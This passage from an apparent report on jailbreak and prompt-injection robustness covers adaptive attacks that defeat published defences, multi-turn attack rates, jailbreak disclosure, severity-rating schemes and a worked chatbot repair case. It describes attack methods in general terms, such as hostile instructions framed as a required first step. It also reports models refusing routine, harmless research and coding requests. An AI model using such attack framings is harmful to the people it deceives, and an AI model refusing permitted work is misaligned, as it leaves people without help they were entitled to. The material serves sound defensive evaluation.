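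Any large developer can probably afford to meet a standard for resistance to attack. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, attributes most of the recent gains in robustness to companies' investment in safeguards, and only a modest share to more capable models. Agreeing on how to test may take longer. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is still no accepted way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

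### Attacks designed for the defence

The best evidence that a fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their methods to each one. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

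One of the 12, called Prompt Sandwiching, protects against prompt injection by repeating the user's request after any text from outside, so that the model doesn't lose track of it. A standard list of attacks succeeded about 1 per cent of the time. The researchers then used an automated attack program, which succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Many of its attacks presented the hostile instruction as a step the model had to complete before doing what the user wanted, and repeating the user's request does little to stop such attacks.

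Defences that train the model on examples of known attacks did no better. For one of them, MetaSecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Nasr and colleagues explain that a model trained this way learns to resist the attacks in its training data, while a real attacker will use others. Researchers who studied attacks on image-recognition systems had learned this years earlier. Attacks also got past four classifiers that screen for hostile text, succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth.

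The study also offers a small test of Kerckhoffs's principle. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a different, hidden request and checks whether the model tries to take the same actions. Keeping MELON's design secret stopped some attacks, but the program still got past it 76 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent when the program had information about the design.

These results do not show how much computing power an attacker would need to break the defences, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on it. Against the classifiers, their program also had access to the classifier's confidence in each verdict, which an outsider might not have. They used different methods and test sets for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They mostly tested each defence by itself, whereas a company would combine several.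 The study does show that a success rate near zero on a list of old attacks is very weak evidence of security.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of cases, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the program succeeded 69 per cent of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because 500 people trying different ideas have many more chances than one program. But real attackers also work in large numbers, so the collective result is more useful to developers.

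### Single messages and conversations

Many benchmarks score the answer to a single message, although an attacker can continue the conversation after a refusal. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) found that people who attacked over several turns succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against defences where automated, single-message attacks had reported success rates in the single digits.

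Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, made the comparison on a larger scale at Cisco. They sent 2,006 single messages to each of 15 closed models, and made 6,986 attacks during longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.2 per cent of the single messages and 11.2 per cent of the attacks in conversation. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7 and 24.7 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro on 18.1 and 73.4 per cent. The single-message results alone would have shown almost no difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4.

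A setting could affect resistance to attack as much as the choice of model. Grok 4.1 Fast failed on 88 per cent of the conversational attacks with its reasoning mode off, and on about 43 per cent with it on. A customer who turns reasoning off to save time or money may not realise that this also affects how well the model resists attack.

Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations than in single messages, one of them by almost 35 percentage points. Extra turns can't make an attacker worse off, because anyone who can send several messages can also send just one, so the likely explanation is that the two tests used different attacks. If so, the other models' gaps can't be due entirely to the number of turns either. The rates for conversations may also understate the danger. Conley and Chang counted each attack separately, and conversations contained nearly five attacks on average,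 so the share of conversations with at least one success was probably higher.

Cisco tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add, so these rates are not the failure rates of any particular product. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says such guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The airline should therefore test its own chatbot in long conversations, with the settings it intends to use.

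### Refusing harmless requests

Timm and colleagues sent only harmful requests, so a system that refused everything would have scored as well as the best models in their test. The airline's requirement on valid refunds guards against this mistake. The equivalent for a general-purpose model is to test it with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

An early test of this kind, XSTest, has 450 prompts that mix harmless questions that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now lists it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the better models. Scale AI's *Fortress* matches the two types more closely, pairing each of its 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic. Experienced red-teamers wrote the adversarial prompts, which cover weapons, political violence and crime. One might ask for a plan to repeat a crime, while its harmless counterpart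 asks for a historical account of it.

Each harmful prompt has four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains specific dangerous information. Three language models answer the questions by majority vote. The risk score is the average percentage of questions answered "yes". A score of 20 could mean that a fifth of the responses were fully harmful or that all of them were slightly harmful, so the score is not an attack success rate. A separate model checks how many of the harmless prompts the tested model refused.

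These results are for older models, so they illustrate the trade-off and not the current ranking:

| Model | Average risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the five models but refused more than a fifth of harmless prompts. The trade-off is not fixed, because some models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Claude 4 Opus, for example, did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both measures. The refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience, since they rarely ask about subjects this close to weapons and terrorism.

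Refusals of legitimate work can be a severe problem for biologists. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compares 61 routine research tasks with 46 fictional ones that conceal a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones. Many of the systems refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. They apparently reacted more to the subject of a request than to its danger, which would have looked like caution in a test with only hazardous tasks.

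Some organisations combine both measures into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that draws on five tests, including a version of FORTRESS and one that applies common jailbreaking techniques. The index averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

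The choice of weights can decide which model scores higher. Suppose model A refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and answers 80 per cent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90 per cent and answers 96 per cent. With equal weights, B scores 93 and A scores 89. If refusals count three times as much, A scores 93.5 and B scores 91.5. A hospital and a toy company might reasonably want different weights, so the separate figures are more useful to them than the combined score.

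Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias, where people disagree about the right answer. It tests closed models through their makers' services but runs downloadable models without classifiers. This is realistic because an attacker could also run them that way, but a company that adds its own classifiers to a downloadable model should expect a different result.

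### Results at the end of 2026

Newer models have replaced most of those in the FAR.AI and Cisco comparisons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company last updated on 2 December 2026, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. It keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. These are three of its newest reports:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
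|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low but not negligible. If every attempt at a chemical request had the same independent 1.4 per cent chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra, 100 attempts would have a 76 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The true figure could be much lower if a few weak spots account for most of the successes, or higher if attackers learn from their failures. The rates also don't show whether any of these models has a universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's sense, because many attacks that each work on one request can produce the same average as one attack that works on many.

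Gray Swan also runs public contests. In the one it held from 16 to 27 November, participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8 per cent broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Success was uneven among participants too. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 ever succeeded, but they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages. Even so, a builder who recruited ten participants at random could easily get only one or two who could break anything, and would probably think her system safer than it was.

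## Receiving reports and rating their severity

Gray Swan's November contest produced about 160,000 successful attacks in twelve days. No company could study each one, and most wouldn't be worth studying individually. A developer with more findings than its engineers can handle has to decide which to address immediately and which can wait for the next version.

An attack's success rate is a poor guide to its severity. Suppose an airline receives three reports about its chatbot. One describes a role-play that produces swearing every time. Another describes a wording that gets an undeserved $500 refund in one attempt out of twenty. The third comes from a woman whose former partner got her itinerary out of the chatbot on his thirtieth attempt. The swearing has the highest success rate and matters least. The airline should deal with the itinerary first, because one success could lead to an assault.

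The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw in ordinary software a numerical severity score, which helps companies decide what to patch first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security practitioners, argues that jailbreaks need something similar because nobody will ever eliminate them. The order of fixes matters more when builders can't fix every flaw.

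### Where outsiders can send a report

Many software companies run a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, or a disclosure programme, which gives them an address for reports and some rules but often no money. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) described what the main AI developers offered for jailbreaks in August. In this table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and NDA for non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep information secret.

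| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (CBRN) | Bounty | Acceptance into the programme, an NDA, no publication without consent |
| Anthropic (cyber, Fable 5 only) | Disclosure programme, unpaid | Open to anyone, no NDA, publication once the timing is agreed |
| OpenAI (CBRN) | Bounty | Acceptance into the programme and an NDA |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No promise of action |
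| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Outside the company's bounty programme |

Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws.

Rich Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the July comparison of four models. They point out that a researcher who finds a CBRN jailbreak has no safe way to report it if they can't get into a bounty programme or won't sign the NDA. If the researcher posts it publicly, criminals could use it before the company fixes it. The researcher may also face legal trouble, because searching for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies, and their promises not to pursue well-meaning security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that it had produced instructions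 for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Their other main complaint is about secrecy. The bounty NDAs cover findings even after the company has fixed them. They also leave it unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. The older custom in computer security was an embargo of a few months, during which the finder could still privately tell other affected companies. The companies rate the severity of reports themselves, often by criteria that outsiders can't see. They have a reason to rate it low, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing.

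Barton-Cooper and Gleave have stronger evidence about what the programmes cover than about the companies' motives. They suggest that fear of lawsuits may lead developers to ignore reports, since a written record of a danger could later help prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who warned of this in 2024, and OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill to limit developers' liability. This shows that companies worry about lawsuits, but an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

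Google has defended its position by saying that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long repairs take, it would benefit from hearing about a serious jailbreak early, because it could watch for the technique in the meantime. A thumbs-down button doesn't help much because users can mark an answer as unsafe but can't explain the method that produced it.

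Anthropic has accepted part of the criticism. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it has written that a lack of legitimate, well-paid reporting channels is a risk, because someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market instead. But so far it pays only for reports made through the programme that requires an NDA.

There is a good argument for some secrecy. Once users have installed a software patch, publishing the flaw does them little harm. But a jailbreak that a company has blocked may work again after a small change, so its full text could remain dangerous for much longer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected companies.

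In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house to receive jailbreaks, rate them by one standard, warn every affected company at once and publish how long each took to respond. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's process. The tool still depends on developers choosing to take part.

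AI companies already share some information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, the forum's executive director listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include SpaceXAI, which makes the model that did worst in FAR.AI's comparison. A clearing house could include SpaceXAI, but it would need very good security because it would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks.

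### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about the severity of one jailbreak took two of Anthropic's models offline for more than two weeks. The fullest account is *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by Anthropic, which has a great deal at stake.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

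The US government learned of the Amazon report and, on Friday 12 June, applied export controls to both models. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

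Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor because it gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic describes what the Amazon researchers obtained as routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards block only out of caution.

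This is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in the report, but what else the technique could have done matters more. If the Amazon researchers tried it on easy vulnerabilities, weaker models' success on the same ones doesn't show that the technique would have failed on harder ones that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the underlying model's unique abilities, but it doesn't describe the tests behind that statement, so readers can't check it.

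Anthropic's account doesn't include the government's reasons. Officials treated the matter as an emergency, imposing the order three days after the launch with no time to prepare. They also applied it to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards by design. This suggests they were worried about who could use the underlying model, not only about one way around Fable 5's defences.

Government testers may have been less alarmed. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment would include the earlier safeguards, whose failure had led to the controls.

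Outside experts give each side some support. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the Amazon finding an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", but they also argue that narrow jailbreaks in high-risk fields are dangerous. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a July comparison that found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that works on at least three quarters of harmful requests. This supports Anthropic's general claim about its safeguards, but it doesn't show how serious the June finding was, because FAR.AI was looking for broad jailbreaks and published its results after Anthropic had strengthened the defences.

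The next dispute of this kind may be just as hard for outsiders to judge. In August, Semafor's *View* column reported that the White House had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating the cyber risks of advanced models, but did not plan to publish the details. A company that doesn't know what the government considers severe can't tell which reports might get its product suspended. The columnist, however, thought the secrecy mattered little because the government did not yet have much of a method to hide.

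### The safety margin

Anthropic defends Fable 5 largely with a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it sets its classifiers to block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks any that score above a chosen line. Suppose also that 100 out of 10,000 requests about computer security are harmful.

| Line | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) |
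|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 100 |
| 50 | 97 | 600 |
| 30 | 99 | 2,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 stops seven more harmful requests but blocks 500 more harmless ones, or about 71 for each harmful request stopped. That ratio rises to 700 when the threshold drops from 50 to 30. The people whose harmless requests are blocked are mostly programmers and security staff doing their jobs.

The margin also weakens some jailbreaks. Suppose a disguise lowers a request's apparent danger by 25 points. A dangerous request that would have scored 90 now scores 65, which gets past a line at 80 but not one at 30. A request for fairly routine help that would have scored 45 now scores 20 and passes even the stricter line. With the stricter line, this jailbreak only gets the attacker help that falls within the margin, though a better disguise could still get the dangerous request through.

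Anthropic calls a jailbreak of this sort minor, as distinct from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which gets the model to do one specific dangerous thing, and a universal jailbreak, which gets it to do a whole class of them. On 30 June, the company said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far had been minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

Anthropic says it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. In a more detailed description from July, it sorts security work into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It blocks prohibited uses such as writing ransomware. It also blocks high-risk work that honest professionals do every day, such as penetration testing, until it can better check who is asking. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find counts as low risk, but the classifiers still block a large fraction of these requests. The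 benign category includes debugging and fixing known flaws, and any blocks there are probably false positives.

After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop an attacker who adapts it. The company admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how many more. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. This makes a false positive less disruptive than a refusal, though users still lose the abilities they chose Fable 5 for.

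### Anthropic's draft severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic complained that neither developers nor governments had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. In July, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

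- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target or task the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
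- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak might need a very skilled prompter but produce something that even an expert hacker couldn't have made. If a jailbreak produces many false leads that an expert has to sort through, its capability score falls, because the attacker still needs the knowledge the model was supposed to provide.

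Because of the discoverability axis, how a company treats the people who report flaws can affect how severe a flaw is rated. A jailbreak is less severe while its finder keeps it confidential, and becomes more severe if the finder gives up on the company and posts it online.

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, raters assign it CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, they add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but never lower. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other unrepaired flaws.

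The rule against lowering the level partly addresses the complaint about companies that grade themselves, because a developer can't reduce the level after reaching a high total. It can still give low scores, and the capability score leaves the most room for this because a zero there ends the process. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would probably score zero, since other models could do everything in the report. That score may be right, but Anthropic made the model, ran the comparison and drafted the scale, so an independent rater would be most useful at this step.

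Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, so the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

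A rating therefore needs a date, because it can fall even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. Lowering it makes sense when engineers are deciding what to work on, since blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere achieves little. It is more troubling when that help comes from another company's badly defended model. If SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI broke cheaply, can give an attacker the same help as a jailbroken Fable 5, the Fable 5 jailbreak adds little and should score low. But SpaceXAI could make the same argument by pointing to a third company's model, and then nobody's jailbreak would count as severe. Raters could avoid this by scoring capability gain twice, once against everything attackers can get and once against only what other companies' models provide with their safeguards working.

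### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyberattacks. It uses four factors much like Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes how each runs from 0 to 3:

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Abilities close to those of the model without safeguards |
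| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort to run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two factors measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The framework adds the results to reach a final rating from low to critical. A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but the company should handle it through its ordinary policies and security ratings. For example, a jailbroken model that helps someone flood a website with traffic offers little that attackers can't already buy on the black market.

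According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which addresses a weakness of simple addition. Suppose a well-known trick gives attackers a very slight advantage but works for many purposes and is easy for anyone to use. It scores 1 for capability gain and 3 for everything else, a total of 10 out of 12. A secret technique that unlocks the model's full power for one task, in the hands of one skilled person, scores 3 for capability gain and 0 for the rest, a total of 3. Simple addition makes the trick look more than three times as serious as the secret technique. A ceiling would lower the trick's total, and a floor would raise the technique's.

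Anthropic's draft simply adds the scores once the capability score is above zero. Raters can raise a severity level that is too low, but they aren't allowed to lower one that is too high. Overrating some trivial jailbreaks is probably the safer mistake, though it takes engineers away from the serious ones.

The Forum's capability scale uses two different baselines for a jailbroken model: other tools for a score of zero, and the same model without safeguards for a score of three. A completely jailbroken weak model may be as capable as its unprotected version yet no better than a free alternative, so both scores seem to apply. The scale works better for the most advanced models, because removing their safeguards gives attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere. For those models, a builder can measure the upper end by giving the same tasks to a helpful-only model.

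Tom's Hardware noticed that the Forum's version strongly resembles Anthropic's draft but had no confirmation that Anthropic contributed to it. Anthropic probably did, since it helped to found the Forum, whose members also include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then.

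### 0DIN's weighted formula

0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, rates them very differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each one a score out of 10:

```
score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × S + 0.30 × Q)
```

*V* is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak works on, and *M* is the share of tested models. *S* is the share of forbidden subjects it can reach, or zero if it can't be adapted to other subjects. *Q* is the average quality of the answers, which reflects how detailed and correct they are. In 0DIN's published example, a jailbreak works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average quality of 80 per cent:

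```
10 × (0.150 + 0.105 + 0.200 + 0.240) = 6.95
```

To see what the weights assume, we can put two extreme jailbreaks through the same formula, using 0DIN's limits of five companies and 31 models:

| Jailbreak | Companies | Models | Subjects | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0DIN's example | 3 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 80% | 6.95 |
| Works everywhere, but the answers are useless | 5 of 5 | 31 of 31 | All | 0% | 7.00 |
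| Works on one model and one subject, with perfect answers | 1 of 5 | 1 of 31 | Not adaptable | 100% | 3.55 |

The useless jailbreak scores slightly higher than the published example and nearly twice as high as the one with perfect answers. Changing the weights would not easily correct this, because quality would need about 48 per cent of the total weight, with the others reduced in proportion, before the jailbreak with perfect answers scored higher than the useless one. Multiplying by quality instead of adding it would give the useless jailbreak a score of zero.

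0DIN avoids the worst cases of this by accepting a jailbreak for a bounty only if its answers score at least 70 per cent on a standard test, or 80 per cent on the copyright test. But a jailbreak that works on every model tested with 70 per cent quality scores 9.1, so reach still affects the score heavily. The score also depends on how many models the researcher tries. If the researcher in 0DIN's example tested 31 models instead of ten and the jailbreak still worked only on the same seven, its score would fall to 6.24, although it would be just as dangerous to anyone using those seven.

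The formula has no term for uplift. 0DIN's subjects range from copyright to biological weapons, and each counts the same towards *S*. A jailbreak that reveals only information available in any library can therefore score as high as one that reveals something new, and its score won't fall if other tools later provide the same information. One of 0DIN's rules resembles a check for uplift. It requires a jailbreak to work on at least one model from outside xAI, Mistral and Cohere, because 0DIN found some of those companies' models too willing to break content rules even without a jailbreak.

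The emphasis on reach makes more sense for an organisation that deals with many companies than for a single developer. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models needs five repairs, but neither Anthropic's draft nor the Forum's framework has a factor for the number of companies affected. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would need such a factor. 0DIN has also kept developing its method. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, announced seven scoring attributes and said the scores help standardise how 0DIN sorts and discloses jailbreaks.

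None of these schemes would help the airline much with its three reports. Getting an undeserved refund takes no hacking ability, and Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud. 0DIN would give a low score to a wording that works on one company's chatbot. Business Standard reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the jailbreak technique. The airline can estimate the consequences of the refund flaw in dollars. A gang that made 1,000 attempts a day, with one success in twenty, would take $25,000 a day until somebody noticed. The airline can't put a dollar figure on the release of an itinerary, so it should give any such release its highest rating, even if the attack rarely works.

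## Turning findings into repairs

The airline has given its highest rating to the report about the woman whose former partner got her itinerary from the chatbot. It now has to stop him from doing this again and stop others from doing the same with methods he didn't try.

### One finding from report to regression test

The man posed as the woman and asked where her suitcase was. On his thirtieth attempt, the chatbot mentioned which flight she was on. The airline switches off the chatbot's luggage tracing while its engineers investigate, and sends passengers to a telephone line.

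The engineers try to reproduce the failure on a test copy of the system that contains only invented passengers. They replay the successful conversation 200 times, and the attack works only eight times, or 4 per cent, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If they had stopped after 20 replays, they would have had a 44 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and might have dismissed the report. They also record the model's version and settings, since changing either could alter the result.

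Finding the cause is harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that developers have little insight into why a prompt produced a harmful answer, or which other prompts would do the same, whereas they can usually reproduce and explain an ordinary security flaw. The airline's engineers can't explain why the model revealed the flight in eight conversations but not in 192 others. They make more progress by asking how the model got the itinerary. The booking system was supposed to release it only after the passenger entered a code from her phone, but only the itinerary lookup function enforces that rule. The luggage function passes the model the whole booking record without checking for a code.

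The engineers then look for other attacks that exploit the same cause or do the same harm. They read the code and find that the functions for meal requests and seat changes also pass on the whole record. They search the logs for other people who may have exploited these flaws. The airline's adviser on stalking points out that revealing the suitcase's location is dangerous too, because the owner of a bag that has just arrived in Lisbon is probably nearby.

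Training the model to disclose less would still leave it with access to the itinerary, so the engineers change the ordinary software instead. All three functions now require the code, and each passes the model only the details it needs. The drawback is that passengers who packed their phone in the missing suitcase will have to take a passport to an airport desk.

The old conversation now fails every time, but other attacks may still work, so two testers read a description of the repair and look for a way around it. On the second day, one of them persuades the chatbot to change the phone number on a booking by giving the passenger's name and date of birth, which the former partner also knows. The code then goes to the attacker's phone. The repair had made the phone number more valuable to an attacker without protecting it any better. The engineers now require a code from the old phone before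 anyone can change the number, and the testers look for a way around the new repair.

The airline keeps both failures as regression tests, which run automatically on every new version. One checks that no function releases a booking record without a code. It depends only on ordinary software, so one run per version is enough. The other replays the conversation and depends on the model, so the airline would need 74 runs for a 95 per cent chance of catching a failure that occurs 4 per cent of the time. The airline also adds some genuine requests about lost luggage to check that the repairs haven't shut out honest passengers.

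### Choosing a repair

The airline could write a rule that covers its flaw almost completely. The builder of a general-purpose chatbot often can't, and has to choose among measures that each stop only some attacks. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Repair | Time needed | What it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reported wording | Hours | That wording and close copies | A growing list of special cases |
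| Train the model further | Weeks | Possibly a whole class of attacks, but this is hard to predict | More refusals of harmless requests, and a changed model to test |
| Retrain a classifier | Hours to days | Attacks that resemble the examples | More false positives |
| Change the product's configuration | A day to several weeks | Attacks that need the closed route | Lost or slower features |
| Limit access | Hours | Attacks by people who lose access | Honest users lose access too |
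| Monitor for people searching for an attack | Weeks to build, then minutes or hours per case | Attacks that take many attempts on the live product | Staff time, less privacy, mistaken bans |

Further training is the least predictable of these because it can change how the model answers requests unrelated to the flaw. The builder therefore has to repeat all the regression tests, including those for harmless requests. A configuration change is easier to check, but it helps only if the attack depends on something the builder can remove.

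Builders often combine a quick, narrow repair with a broader one. In Microsoft's video-processing product, updating the old component removed the known flaw, and isolating the component limited the damage that undiscovered flaws could do.

Monitoring leaves the flaw in place and tries to catch attackers before they find it. Suppose a monitor flags one failed attempt in ten, and staff ban an account after five flags. An attacker then gets about 50 failed attempts per account. If one attempt in twenty works, he has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding within 50 attempts, so the ban will usually come too late. If only one in a thousand works, he will need about 20 accounts on average. Monitoring is therefore most useful once other repairs have removed the easy attacks.

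### Repairs that fit only the examples

A repair can stop every reported attack and still miss others that differ only slightly. Suppose testers have 60 wordings that make the airline's chatbot produce abusive text: 40 use role-play and 20 ask for a translation. The engineers see 30 of the role-play wordings and write a filter that blocks them all. When they try it on the 30 wordings they haven't seen, it blocks six of the ten role-plays and one of the 20 translation requests.

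The perfect score on the first 30 shows only that the engineers can block text they have already read. The other 30 are held-out attacks, which nobody used in making the repair, so they better indicate how well the filter will block new ones. If the engineers had held out only role-plays, they would have estimated that the filter blocks 60 per cent of unseen attacks and missed its near-total failure on translations. They need new held-out attacks after each revision, because they will have adjusted the filter to stop the old ones.

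*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods of repair in this way. It argued that, since no defence had proved invulnerable, developers should also learn to notice new jailbreaks quickly and block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples.

The researchers used six kinds of jailbreak against three language models, each with a classifier that screened incoming requests. They gave each repair method as little as one successful example of each kind. To give the method more material, they had another language model attempt 1,000 variations per kind, aimed at different harmful goals. They tested the repairs on new attacks of the same kinds and on altered versions, such as the same trick with a different cipher. They measured false positives on harmless requests from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

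Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each kind of attack, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the same kinds and more than 15 on altered versions. A filter that looked for suspicious patterns of text also cut the success rate on familiar kinds more than 15-fold, but it did much worse on altered attacks. A builder who tested only the familiar kinds might have chosen the filter because it was simpler.

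Much of the retrained classifier's success came from the machine-written variations. Without them, about 12 per cent of attacks across the two sets still succeeded, compared with about 1.3 per cent when the researchers used the full number of variations. The variations helped even though some were not what the researchers had asked for. When asked for a version of one jailbreak aimed at bomb-making, the model wrote a request for a device to warn a community about emergencies.

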